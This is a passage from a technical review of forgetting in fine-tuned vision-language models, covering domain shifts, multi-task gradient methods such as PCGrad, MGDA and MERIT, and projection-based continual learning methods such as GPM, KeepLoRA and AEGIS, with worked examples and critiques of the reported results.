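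The −10.40 is the change in ImageWikiQA accuracy from a starting value given as 53.35% in one place and 53.25% in another. So the fine-tuning slightly helped the model name objects in new kinds of images but lowered its accuracy by about 10 points when the question changed. If the column is mislabelled, the main table has no ImageWikiQA results for the other training settings and can't show whether any of them avoids the loss. According to the text, the loss also occurs with LoRA.

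Li and colleagues' remedy is to mix other data into the training. They replaced half the ImageNet questions with examples from one of three datasets:

- Questions asking for the names of flowers barely improved ImageWikiQA accuracy.
- Questions about the text on book covers helped more.
- LLaVA-665K, a broad collection of instructions, helped most and cost only about one point on ImageNet.

The flower data is a useful control because all three mixtures halved the number of ImageNet questions, so that reduction can't explain the improvement. The improvement seems to come from the variety of questions, and the added data didn't need to contain ImageNet photos. Raising the share of LLaVA-665K to 70% brought no further gain.

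### A shift that remains without the image

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Expertise*, found that mixing data may leave much of the internal change in place. They studied versions of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL fine-tuned on biomedical, food or remote-sensing data. For the same input, they subtracted the original model's internal vector h_base from the fine-tuned model's vector h_ft, then averaged over many inputs:

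δ = average of [h_ft(x) − h_base(x)]

This average shift did not shrink when the correct images were replaced. Its relative size was 0.265 with the correct images, 0.285 with blank ones and 0.282 with random noise, which suggests that fine-tuning had not mainly taught the model to read medical or satellite images. Zeng and colleagues call this a persistent domain prior, meaning a push towards the style of the training domain regardless of what the image shows.

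The biomedical model also relied less on images when it answered general questions. Swapping the correct image for a different one raised the loss on the right answer by 1.05 for the original model but only 0.73 for the fine-tuned model. The pattern was less consistent for questions from the training domains, where the fine-tuned model was sometimes more sensitive to the swap.

On MMStar, biomedical fine-tuning cut accuracy from 55.0% to 34.7%. Zeng and colleagues then subtracted part of the shift from the fine-tuned model's internal vectors as it answered, without changing its weights:

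h_new = h_ft − αδ

With α = 0.6 at eight layers, accuracy rose to 45.7%, recovering 54% of the loss. Larger values of α destroyed the model's performance, and subtracting the shift from the other two domains made accuracy worse. Random vectors of the same size gave at most a small average improvement that varied widely between runs.

This is better evidence of surviving knowledge than a recovery after further training. The researchers subtracted the same vectors for every question, and those vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions. The fine-tuned model must still have had much of the knowledge behind the recovered answers. The 54% figure may be slightly too high because the team chose the best α using the same 600 test questions.

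The other 46% of the loss remains unexplained, and Zeng and colleagues accept that some of it may come from knowledge being erased from the weights. The same method recovered 46% of the loss in a biomedical LLaVA-NeXT but only 2% in an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which feeds image information into its language model in a different way.

A shift can also exist without causing much harm. The biomedical model that Zeng and colleagues trained themselves had a clear shift but scored 55.5% on MMStar, the same as the original model in that comparison. Another version, trained with a penalty on weight changes, had a shift about 36 times as large and the same score, so the size of the shift is not a reliable measure of the damage.

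They also propose preventing the shift by penalising the squared difference between the two models' average internal vectors at one layer. This reduced the shift at that layer from 25.8 to 0.7. They have not yet tested whether the penalty prevents the collapse on MMStar, because the model they trained without it never collapsed.

In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, replacing half the biomedical data with general instructions shrank the internal shift by only 5% and closed about 20% of the gap in sensitivity to images. It also reduced the loss on general questions from 0.87 to 0.75. Varied data can evidently improve a model's answers while leaving most of the internal shift in place. This does not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' remedy, because the two teams measured different things.

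### If an ability comes back, was it ever forgotten?

Recoveries like these suggest an argument that much of what researchers call forgetting is not a loss of knowledge. If an ability drops after training on one task and returns after training on another that doesn't teach it, the argument goes, the knowledge must have been in the model all along.

One weak point is the claim that the later task doesn't teach the lost ability. Medical questions can't teach a model school science, but they give it practice in reading a question, looking at an image and answering in words. If training on counting had damaged those general skills, medical training could have repaired them. In that case the model would have kept its knowledge of science and relearned how to use it.

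Another problem is that training on the later task changes the weights again. As in the two-weight example, this can happen to undo an earlier change without any old data. The recovery shows that the model was still close to a good solution, but not that it could have used the old ability before training on the later task.

Tests that don't change the weights, such as grading answers by content or subtracting a fixed vector, avoid this problem. A developer could also retrain the damaged model on a few examples of the old task, and retrain a similar model that never learned the task on the same examples. If the damaged model improves much faster, it has kept something useful from its earlier training.

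A failed recovery is harder to interpret than a successful one. Zeng and colleagues couldn't reverse part of the drop in MMStar performance. The model may have lost the underlying knowledge, or recovering it may require a different correction. Recovery experiments can set a minimum for how much knowledge survived, but they can't show that the rest was lost.

Even when the knowledge survives, distinguishing the problem from forgetting doesn't help the person using the model. Full fine-tuning on counting cut LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on medical questions from 34.8% to 3.7%, before the model had trained on any medical data. A clinic using that model would get almost no correct answers, and a clearer prompt might not help, since the prompt already asked for yes or no where the question allowed it.

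To choose a remedy, a developer needs to know whether the model has lost knowledge or only changed its answer habits. If a changed habit seems responsible, training with varied answer formats and mixed instructions is worth trying first because it needs no data from the earlier tasks. If the model has lost the knowledge, the developer will probably have to use examples from those tasks or limit how far the weights or outputs can change.

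Superficial errors can be hard to notice and can do at least as much harm as essential ones. A format check can easily reject a bounding box where a letter is required, but it can't detect a valid letter chosen out of habit or a fluent medical description that is barely based on the scan.

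## Combining gradients when tasks are trained together

A developer who has all the data can train a model on birds, counting and medicine together, but performance on one task can still suffer. In the earlier example with two weights, a step along the sum of the gradients raised B's loss when A's gradient was ten times as long as B's. Researchers have proposed several other ways to combine the gradients. All of them need every task's gradient at the same weights, so they suit joint training but not training on tasks in sequence when the earlier data is gone.

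### PCGrad

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute every task's gradient separately.
2. Compare one task's gradient g_i with another task's gradient g_j. If their inner product is negative, remove the part of g_i that lies along g_j: g_i ← g_i − (g_i·g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j.
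3. Repeat this for g_i with each of the remaining tasks, in random order, always using their original gradients.
4. Do the same for every task, add up the results and give the sum to the optimizer.

In the example, g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (−0.6, 0.8) have an inner product of −0.6. PCGrad turns g_A into (0.64, 0.48) and g_B into (0, 0.8), which add up to (0.64, 1.28). This is 1.6 times the plain sum, (0.4, 0.8), so PCGrad changes only the length of the step, as it does for any two conflicting gradients of equal length.

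When g_A is (10, 0), the projected gradients are (6.4, 4.8) and (0, 0.8), and their sum is (6.4, 5.6). At a learning rate of 0.1, this step lowers B's loss by 0.06, whereas the plain sum raised it by 0.50, but A's loss falls by only 6.4 instead of 9.4. With two tasks, a small PCGrad step never raises either loss to first order, because each projected gradient is orthogonal to the other task's original gradient. This isn't guaranteed with three or more tasks, because removing a conflict with one task can bring back a conflict with another.

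Yu and colleagues don't regard conflict as harmful in itself. They expect PCGrad to help when the gradients conflict, differ a lot in length and point along directions of high curvature. They prove that a single PCGrad step then reaches a lower total loss than an ordinary step, provided that

cos(g_A, g_B) ≤ −2‖g_A‖‖g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖² + ‖g_B‖²)

and that the curvature and the learning rate are high enough. For gradients of equal length, the right-hand side is −1, so only exactly opposite gradients qualify. When one is ten times as long as the other, it is about −0.2, and the example's cosine of −0.6 qualifies easily. But the learning rate that the proof requires is very high. On a quadratic loss, an ordinary step of that size would not lower the total loss at all, so the theorem doesn't cover training at a well-chosen learning rate.

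PCGrad can also stop too early. If the two task gradients are (10, 0) and (−1, 0), both projections are zero and the model's parameters don't change, although a small gradient-descent step using the sum of the gradients would lower the total loss. Such a point is called Pareto-stationary, which means that some weighted average of the task gradients, with no negative weights, is zero (here the weights are 1/11 and 10/11). No small step from it lowers every task's loss to first order. Yu and colleagues expect the noise in small batches to keep the gradients from being exactly opposite in practice.

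### MGDA and CAGrad

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) dates from 2012, and *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted it to deep networks. It looks at all the weighted averages of the task gradients and steps along the shortest one:

minimise ‖Σ w_i g_i‖, with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1

If the shortest average has length zero, the model's weights are at a Pareto-stationary point and MGDA stops. Otherwise, the step lowers every task's loss to first order, and by the same amount for every task whose gradient has a positive coefficient in the average. MGDA can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, so the final balance between the tasks depends on where training began.

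Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, wanted to keep the average loss as the goal. Their method, CAGrad, starts from the average gradient g₀ and searches nearby for the step d that does the most for whichever task gains least:

maximise the smallest g_i·d, with ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

The constant c sets how far the step may depart from g₀. At c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent, and for very large c it approaches MGDA. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss for any c below 1.

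The table shows the methods applied to g_A = (10, 0) and g_B = (−0.6, 0.8) at a learning rate of 0.1. MGDA and CAGrad are based on averages of the gradients, so their steps are shorter than those of methods based on sums.

| Method | Direction of the step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss | Weight on g_B relative to g_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (9.4, 0.8) | −9.40 | +0.50 | 1 |
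| Plain average | (4.7, 0.4) | −4.70 | +0.25 | 1 |
| PCGrad | (6.4, 5.6) | −6.40 | −0.06 | 6.6 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (3.28, 2.29) | −3.28 | +0.01 | 5.7 |
| MGDA | (0.06, 0.75) | −0.06 | −0.06 | 15.1 |

MGDA treats the tasks equally but loses almost all the progress on A. CAGrad still raises B's loss slightly at this value of c, and c would have to be at least 0.53 to prevent that.

### Does plain summation do as well?

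Every step in the table is a weighted sum of the two gradients, so a developer could get PCGrad's direction here more simply by multiplying B's loss by 6.6 (see the last column). *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to changing the weights of the losses from step to step, partly at random when there are more than two tasks.

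Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad, MGDA and several similar methods with plain summation, in which every loss has a weight of 1. The tests covered pairs of overlaid digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces, street scenes, and simulated robot control with 10 or 50 tasks. Plain summation was used with common techniques from single-task training, such as dropout, weight decay and early stopping. None of the other methods consistently beat it. Yu and colleagues had reported gains of more than 30 percentage points in robot control, but Kurin and colleagues believe the baseline in that comparison was weak because it didn't normalise the rewards.

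Their explanation is that the special methods mainly reduce overfitting. On the face data, without dropout or weight decay, these methods began to overfit later than plain summation, but stopping plain summation earlier gave about the same accuracy. They also tested GradDrop, which randomly discards gradient entries depending on how much the entries' signs differ between tasks. A version that ignored the signs did about as well, which is hard to explain if GradDrop works by resolving conflict.

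Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, put more effort into tuning the baseline. They trained small models to translate English into both French and Chinese, using nine fixed mixtures of the two tasks and six learning rates. The best of these 54 models formed a trade-off curve between the two languages. PCGrad, MGDA and the other multi-task methods all produced results on that curve, but none improved on it. When the team replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had about 600,000 examples to French's 41 million, the best fixed mixture did better on unseen text than all of these methods.

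Poorly tuned baselines could explain why earlier papers found gains. Published error rates for plain summation on the face data range from 8.71% to 9.99%. In Xin and colleagues' own tests, plain summation scored 9.23%, PCGrad 9.35% and MGDA 9.53%, a smaller spread than among the published results for plain summation alone. Computing separate gradients for each task also slowed the translation training from about 12 steps a second to about 5. A model four times as deep, trained with plain summation, ran at close to the slower speed and did better on both languages.

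Two teams disagree about whether weighting the task losses equally is enough. On street scenes, where one task's loss is about ten times the other's, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive. Xin and colleagues got most of their best trade-offs by giving the larger loss less than a fifth of the total weight.

This is strong evidence against the special methods on the benchmarks that made them popular, but neither team tested a VLM. In Rao and Rachuri's experiment on Janus-Pro, PCGrad and changing the loss weights both helped little, but there was little conflict to remove.

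### The cost of one gradient per task

Trying out fixed weights is practical for two tasks but not for a hundred, and methods that set the weights automatically also scale poorly. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* estimates what PCGrad would need for 136 tasks and a model with 3 billion parameters. Each step would take 136 backward passes and comparisons between 9,180 pairs of tasks. The gradients alone would fill about 816 gigabytes of memory, more than the 640 gigabytes on a machine with eight A100 processors. One pass through the data would take over 17 days, compared with less than four and a half hours for ordinary joint training.

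LoRA removes most of the memory problem. Tian and colleagues trained up to 75.5 million LoRA weights on LLaMA2-7B, and 136 gradients of that size, one per task, would take up only about 21 gigabytes. Computing time is harder to reduce. A batch of 128 examples, the usual size for LLaVA, can't include an example of every task, so a developer would need much larger batches or have to skip tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest sampling a few tasks at each step and treating the rest as a group.

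*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* offers a shortcut for MGDA that needs only one backward pass. Such shortcuts use gradients with respect to the last features the tasks share, rather than the weights, and they suit networks with a separate output head for each task. A generative VLM has no such heads because it produces every answer with the same final layer.

### MERIT: measuring conflict once, before training

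The method in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, MERIT, avoids these costs by measuring conflict only at the start:

1. Beginning with a model that already follows instructions, compute an average gradient for each dataset from up to 200 examples.
2. Put the cosine similarities between all pairs of datasets in a table, and use principal component analysis to find the main axes along which the datasets disagree.
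3. Split the datasets in half along each axis, balancing the number of examples. One axis gives two groups, two give four and three give eight.
4. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each group, with no communication between the copies.
5. Average the copies' weights once, in proportion to the number of tokens each copy trained on.

The quadratic formula shows why averaging can help. In the earlier bowl, ½(10x² + 0.1y²), copies at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) each have a loss of 5, and their average is at the minimum, where the loss is 0. Averaging copies at (0, 1) and (0, −1) lowers the loss by only 0.05. Averaging therefore helps most when the copies differ along steep directions, and MERIT is designed to produce such differences by separating datasets whose gradients conflict.

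But this argument compares the merged model with the separate copies, not with a jointly trained model. After one pass through the data, a model merged from four groups had a training loss of 1.17, compared with 0.56 for the jointly trained model, and its weights had moved only 38% as far from their starting values as the jointly trained model's had. MERIT seems to learn the new data less thoroughly and to keep more of the original model.

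The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 136 visual tasks. The average score on eight benchmarks was 53.7 before training and 54.3 after joint training. MERIT with eight groups raised it to 57.0 with the same amount of training data, and beat joint training in all five repeated runs. Two controls help to separate the effect of the grouping from that of averaging:

| What the researchers averaged | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
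|---|---|---|---|
| Copies trained on random groups | 54.6 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| Copies trained on MERIT's groups | 55.2 | 55.7 | 57.0 |
| Copies each trained on all the data | 55.4 | 54.9 | – |

With eight copies, splitting at random and averaging accounts for 0.2 points of the 2.7-point gain, and MERIT's choice of groups for the other 2.5. With two copies, the choice of groups adds only 0.6 points, and averaging two full runs does slightly better than MERIT but requires twice as much training.

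Not all of the 2.5 points depend on finding the axes of conflict. On a slightly different set of benchmarks, MERIT averaged 57.2, while K-means clustering, which groups datasets with similar gradients, averaged 56.5 with eight groups.

About half of MERIT's lead over random groups comes from a single benchmark, LLaVA-Wild, a set of open-ended questions about images. The original model scored 53.2 on it. The score fell to 41.9 with joint training and 42.2 with random groups, but only to 52.0 with MERIT. The jointly trained model had started giving very short answers, such as only "love" when asked about the significance of a film scene. Preventing this is useful, but it is not the same as learning the 136 tasks better.

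MERIT's advantage was much smaller in other experiments. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter VLM and 176 data sources, it beat joint training by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 points, about as much as random groups gained in the smaller model. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter starting model, MERIT averaged 61.5 and joint training 60.9, but this lead came entirely from LLaVA-Wild. On the other seven benchmarks, joint training averaged 62.4 and MERIT 60.8. On text-only tasks, MERIT's best average was 58.4, compared with 58.3 for random groups.

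With eight groups, MERIT took 5 hours 24 minutes to train the 3-billion-parameter model, only about an hour longer than joint training, plus roughly two hours to measure the gradients.

### Reducing conflict inside LoRA

Yang and colleagues apply PCGrad to LoRA in a method called Ortho-LoRA. They project the gradients of the A and B matrices separately, reasoning that two tasks might agree about which features to extract (A) but not about how to use them (B). Separate projection can also alter gradients that don't conflict overall, because the contributions of A and B to the inner product can have opposite signs, as can those of different layers.

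In tests on RoBERTa-base, a shared rank-8 LoRA averaged 88.4 with ordinary joint training and 89.6 with Ortho-LoRA, while separate LoRAs for each task averaged 89.9. Ortho-LoRA therefore closed 80% of the gap between joint training and separate LoRAs, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 95%. Training with Ortho-LoRA took 1.4 times as long.

The comparison's baseline is a plain sum with no sign of tuned task weights, which is the weakness Kurin and Xin identified. Yang and colleagues also don't test projection on A and B together, so it isn't clear that treating them separately helps. Results from three tasks on a small text-only model are also weak evidence about VLMs.

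Tian and colleagues' method, mtLoRA, changes the adapters and leaves the gradients alone. It builds on HydraLoRA, in which the tasks share one A matrix and a small router network mixes several B matrices. mtLoRA makes three changes:

- The adapters run alongside whole blocks of the model instead of modifying individual attention matrices.
- A penalty pushes the B matrices towards orthogonality, but mostly in their weaker components, because the strongest ones hold much of what the tasks share.
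- The router can give different parts of the feature vector different mixtures.

Across two image benchmarks and two language benchmarks, mtLoRA averaged 64.0% and HydraLoRA 61.7%. The models were a vision transformer and the text-only LLaMA2-7B, so this is not a test on VLMs either. In a separate breakdown, moving the adapters accounted for 2.1 points of a 2.8-point gain. The move reduced the average conflict between gradients, but it also changed what the adapters can learn, so the gain may have little to do with conflict.

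The orthogonality penalty provides clearer evidence that tasks can be separated too strictly. When Tian and colleagues applied it equally to all components, a moderate penalty raised accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks by 1.7 points. A penalty four times as strong cancelled the gain, probably because it also separated what the tasks had in common.

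## Projecting updates away from protected directions

Gradient projection relies on a stored record of directions from the old task, so it works once the old data is gone, unlike PCGrad and similar methods. Before each update, the training program removes the part of the new gradient that lies along those directions.

### From stored examples to stored gradients

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), keeps a few examples from each earlier task. At every step, it uses them to compute each earlier task's gradient g_k at the current weights. It then looks for the direction d that is closest to the new task's gradient g and conflicts with none of the others:

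minimise ‖d − g‖², with d·g_k ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

If g conflicts with none of them, GEM uses it unchanged. The rule allows positive inner products, so a new task can still improve an old one (*Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators*, 2025). A-GEM, a version that takes less compute, uses one average gradient for all the stored examples and needs only one projection, which has the same form as PCGrad's. Both versions need old data, which a hospital may not allow the developer to keep.

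Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), from *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019), stores gradients instead of examples. After the bird stage, it records how each of the model's outputs on the bird photos would change with the weights. During the counting stage, it makes every gradient orthogonal to all of these records:

g' = g − Σ (g·v_i) v_i

The v_i are orthogonal unit vectors that span the stored gradients. The inner product of g' with g equals ‖g'‖², so a small projected step still lowers the counting loss unless g' is zero. *ONG* (2025), which builds on OGD, relies on this property.

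OGD uses the gradients of the outputs because the gradient of the bird loss is close to zero after the bird stage, while the output gradients are not. For a squared-error loss that the model fits perfectly, the Hessian H is a sum of terms ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of one output, so the curvature term ½ΔθᵀHΔθ is also zero for any step Δθ orthogonal to every ∇f.

The drawback of storing gradients is the memory they take. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the memory required as the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. At two bytes per weight, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and a thousand take 14 terabytes.

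### Storing layer inputs instead

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) introduces a much smaller record, kept separately for each layer. A linear layer turns an input x into Wx. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient for W from one example is δxᵀ. For a batch of n examples it is

G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ

Every row of G is therefore a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, so knowing which directions an old task's inputs occupied is enough to protect that task.

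An update ΔW leaves the layer's old outputs unchanged if ΔWx = 0 for every old input x. To achieve this, the training program finds a set of orthogonal unit vectors that span the old inputs and stores them as the columns of a matrix U. For any vector x, UUᵀx is the part that lies in the protected directions. Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) replaces G with

G' = G(I − UUᵀ)

An old input lies entirely in the protected directions, so UUᵀx = x and G'x = G(x − x) = 0.

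Suppose a layer has two inputs and the old task used only the first, so that U is the single column (1, 0). Projection changes a gradient row of (3, 4) to (0, 4). For an old input of (2, 0), a step along the original row would change the output in proportion to 3 × 2 = 6, but a step along the projected row leaves it unchanged. The layer can still learn the new task through the second input. If the new task's inputs all lie in the protected direction, however, a gradient row such as (3, 0) becomes (0, 0) and the layer learns nothing.

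U can't have more columns than the layer has inputs, however many old examples there were. For a layer with 3,584 inputs, as in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, U holds at most 12.8 million numbers, less than a fifth of the number of weights in one of the model's MLP matrices. But real inputs usually have at least a small component in every direction, so protecting every direction they use would stop all learning. GPM therefore protects only the main directions, so old outputs can still change slightly.

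### Versions for vision-language models

*Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning* (2022) introduced ProGrad, an early projection method for CLIP. ProGrad trains only a few prompt vectors in CLIP's text input and protects the original model's predictions. For each batch, it computes one gradient for the classification loss and another for the KL divergence between the original and tuned models' predictions. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the classification gradient. ProGrad needs no old data because it uses the frozen CLIP's predictions as the reference, but it compares the two models' predictions only on the new task's images.

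*Beyond Anti-Forgetting* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) brought projection to generative VLMs with Fwd-Prompt. This method keeps a pool of 20 trainable prompts and gives the language model the five that best match the image and question. It uses 100 examples from each of the model's earlier datasets to find the main directions of the embeddings that enter the language model. After each new task, it marks which of these directions the task also used, and later tasks can't change the prompts along them. Later tasks can still change the prompts along the other pretrained directions, which lets them build on what the model learned in pretraining.

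Fwd-Prompt, which combines gradient projection with a prompt pool, was tested by training InstructBLIP on one captioning task and three question-answering tasks in sequence, then evaluating it on these and six earlier tasks. The average score was 77.1 with Fwd-Prompt and 59.3 with plain sequential tuning. It fell to 74.8 without the projection and to 63.6 without the prompt pool. Most of the gain therefore came from training prompts instead of a larger part of the model, and the projection added 2.3 points. The average mixes accuracies with caption scores that can exceed 100, so a point doesn't mean the same thing on every task.

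In *GNSP*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the layer-input approach to CLIP on MTIL, the sequence of eleven image-classification datasets. They trained only the feed-forward layers of the image encoder. For each layer they kept a running sum of XᵀX, where the rows of X are the layer's inputs. This matrix does not grow as tasks accumulate, and its singular values show how heavily the old tasks used each direction.

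Almost none of the singular values were zero, so there were hardly any unused directions. Peng and colleagues treated the weakest directions, which together held up to 15% of the total, as free to change. They also trained on 1,000 ImageNet images with two extra losses. One distilled the original CLIP's similarity scores into the new model, and the other repeated CLIP's pretraining objective.

| Training on MTIL, second task order | Transfer | Mean final accuracy |
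|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 56.5 | 63.0 |
| Projection alone | 61.4 | 86.5 |
| Distillation alone | 64.0 | 80.7 |
| Projection and distillation | 65.2 | 87.5 |
| Both, with the pretraining objective | 65.7 | 87.7 |

Projection was better than distillation at preserving earlier tasks but worse at preserving zero-shot ability, which the Transfer score measures. The derivation would suggest this, since inputs from the fine-tuning tasks cover only part of the range of CLIP's pretraining data. The full method also kept CLIP's ability to match photos to captions. It ranked the right caption first for 29.0% of photos in a COCO test, compared with 29.9% for the original model and 9.0% after plain fine-tuning.

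Projection's contribution to the final accuracy is less clear, because training only the feed-forward layers may itself reduce forgetting. Peng and colleagues list a final accuracy of 77.3% for a baseline that supposedly trains only these layers, without projection. But all three of the baseline's scores are identical to those that *iGSP* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives for plain fine-tuning on MTIL's other task order, so the baseline probably doesn't belong to this experiment.

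### Projection inside LoRA

LoRA changes a layer's output by BAx, so the output for an old input x stays the same if Ax = 0. A developer can choose an A with this property, freeze it and train only B. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the gradient for B is GAᵀ, and a step with learning rate η changes the full matrix by −ηGAᵀA. If A's rows are orthogonal and have length 1, multiplying by AᵀA projects onto their span. *KeepLoRA++* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training B alone is therefore equivalent to projecting the full gradient onto that span.

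O-LoRA, from *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023), uses a looser constraint. It assumes that each old task's LoRA matrices already record the main directions of its gradients, so it stores nothing else. It keeps the old matrices fixed and adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

penalty = Σ ‖A_i A_newᵀ‖²

The sum runs over the earlier tasks and is zero when the new A is orthogonal to all the old ones. As *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) explains, this is a penalty, so some overlap can remain if it lowers the new task's loss enough.

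*InfLoRA* (2024) and Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KeepLoRA*, choose A before training and freeze it:

| Method | How it chooses A | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | Random start, then training with the penalty | Directions used by earlier LoRA matrices |
| InfLoRA | Main directions of the new task's inputs, minus protected ones | Main input directions of earlier tasks |
| KeepLoRA | Main directions of the new task's first gradient, minus protected ones | The same, plus the main directions of the pretrained weights |

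KeepLoRA's extra protection needs no pretraining data. To justify this protection, Luo, Zhou and colleagues rebuilt CLIP's attention matrices from only their strongest components. Accuracy held up on general datasets but fell sharply on most specialised ones. They concluded that the strong components hold general knowledge and that new tasks should use the weak directions.

The test involved removing weak components, though, whereas fine-tuning can add strong ones in the same directions. If a general photo's features lie slightly along a weak direction, setting the small weights there to zero barely changes the output, but adding large weights could change it a lot.

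KeepLoRA++ also makes smaller updates in the early layers. For a given first-order improvement on the new task, the bound on second-order harm is lowest when each layer's step multiplier is proportional to 1/κ, where κ is the curvature of the old loss in that layer. A layer with four times the curvature should therefore get a quarter of the multiplier. In Luo, Zhang and colleagues' tests, smaller updates in the early layers preserved transfer and accuracy on the new task, while the reverse schedule harmed both. This agrees with the formula if curvature is higher in the early layers.

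Cui and colleagues' method, iGSP, adds small LoRA modules, called experts, to CLIP and uses a router to combine them. Old experts stay frozen. For each new task, iGSP adds new experts and penalises changes to them, which encourages the router to use old ones. It then discards new experts that the router rarely uses and trains the rest without the penalty. Cui and colleagues describe the penalty as a soft projection, because it shrinks updates to the new experts without forbidding them.

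On the MTIL order in the table above, iGSP reached a mean final accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 67.4% in the paper's own run of plain fine-tuning. The penalty contributed little to this gain. On the other order, final accuracy was 86.8% with no penalty and 86.4% with the strongest one, while the average number of trainable weights fell from 0.63 to 0.56 million. The frozen experts are therefore the more likely reason for the low forgetting.

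### Estimating what pretraining needs

KeepLoRA infers the pretrained directions from the weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, estimate them by having the original model generate stand-in data. They tested the method, EOUPCT, on text-only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each new task it works as follows:

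1. Train a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the text, so that the original model generates data on which a trial step for the new task would do the most damage.
2. Measure the squared difference between the original and current models' internal representations of that data. The gradient of this difference serves as the estimated pretraining gradient.
3. Project both this gradient and the new task's gradient away from the stored gradients of earlier tasks.
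4. If the two still conflict, remove the conflicting part of the new task's gradient, then step along their sum.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained rank-4 LoRA adapters on 15 language tasks and used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, to measure how much general knowledge the models lost. On its science and mathematics questions, Gemma2-9B lost 11.5 points with plain LoRA, 10.3 with O-LoRA and 0.9 with EOUPCT. The differences were smaller for Qwen3-8B, which lost 3.5, 2.9 and 1.4 points respectively.

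These results don't show that the estimated gradient resembles the true one. When training starts, the current model is identical to the original, so the squared difference and its gradient are both zero. The estimate becomes useful only after the model has drifted, when it indicates how to undo the drift. Because the final step includes this gradient, EOUPCT also pulls the model back toward its original behaviour, much as distillation does.

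Removing parts of the method gives another reason for caution. On Qwen3-4B, the score on the same MMLU questions fell by 0.7 points with the full method and 4.5 with plain LoRA. It fell by 3.0 points without the constraint between new-task and pretraining gradients, and by 4.1 without the constraint that keeps the new tasks orthogonal to one another. The constraint between new tasks therefore mattered at least as much for preserving general knowledge as the one designed for that purpose.

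### A robot-control loss with few directions

Developers also fine-tune VLMs to control robots, which can make the models worse at answering questions about images. *AEGIS* (Singh, 2026) studied this problem in PaliGemma2, a 3-billion-parameter VLM. The part of the model that controls the robot predicts continuous movements, and gradients from its squared-error loss flow back into the language model.

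Singh compared the gradients of the two kinds of task in one feed-forward layer. Any gradient matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in order of decreasing strength σ. The share of its energy (the sum of its squared entries) in the first 20 parts is

(σ₁² + … + σ₂₀²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

This share was over 92% for the control loss and about 38% for question answering. The difference is probably due to the output, since a robot movement consists of seven numbers at each time step, while a language model chooses among about 257,000 tokens.

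Singh argues that such a concentrated gradient overwhelms the broader structure that question answering needs. The share of energy alone doesn't establish this, because the harm depends on how much the gradient's directions overlap with the ones that matter for question answering, which the share doesn't measure. A gradient confined to 20 directions doesn't affect the others, which could make it easier to avoid the ones that matter.

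AEGIS first runs the original model on 3,000 visual questions and records the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of each internal feature. This takes about five minutes. During robot training, it computes the same statistics for each robot batch and measures their distance from the stored ones in every layer:

distance = (‖μ − μ₀‖² + ‖σ − σ₀‖²) / number of features

The gradient of the total distance shows which weight changes would increase that distance. In each layer where the control gradient conflicts with the distance gradient, AEGIS removes the conflicting part from the control gradient.

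After 1,500 training steps, accuracy on OK-VQA, which asks questions that need outside knowledge, was as follows:

| Training | OK-VQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.15% |
| Full fine-tuning | 57.36% |
| LoRA | 59.32% |
| Control gradient blocked, movements also trained as tokens | 59.61% |
| AEGIS | 60.23% |

AEGIS kept the original accuracy and made training about 40% slower. Its control loss fell almost as fast as with full fine-tuning, but Singh did not test whether the robot completed its tasks. The reported error ranges come from resampling the test questions, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

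On average, AEGIS removed only 0.62% of the gradient's energy, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.08 with the protected direction. Singh's explanation is that this small component adds up over many steps, which is plausible. If it pointed the same way at every step while the rest of the gradient varied at random, then over 1,500 steps it would add up to about 0.08 × 1,500 = 120 step lengths, compared with roughly √1,500 ≈ 39 for the rest. A control that removed an equally small random component would have tested this explanation directly.

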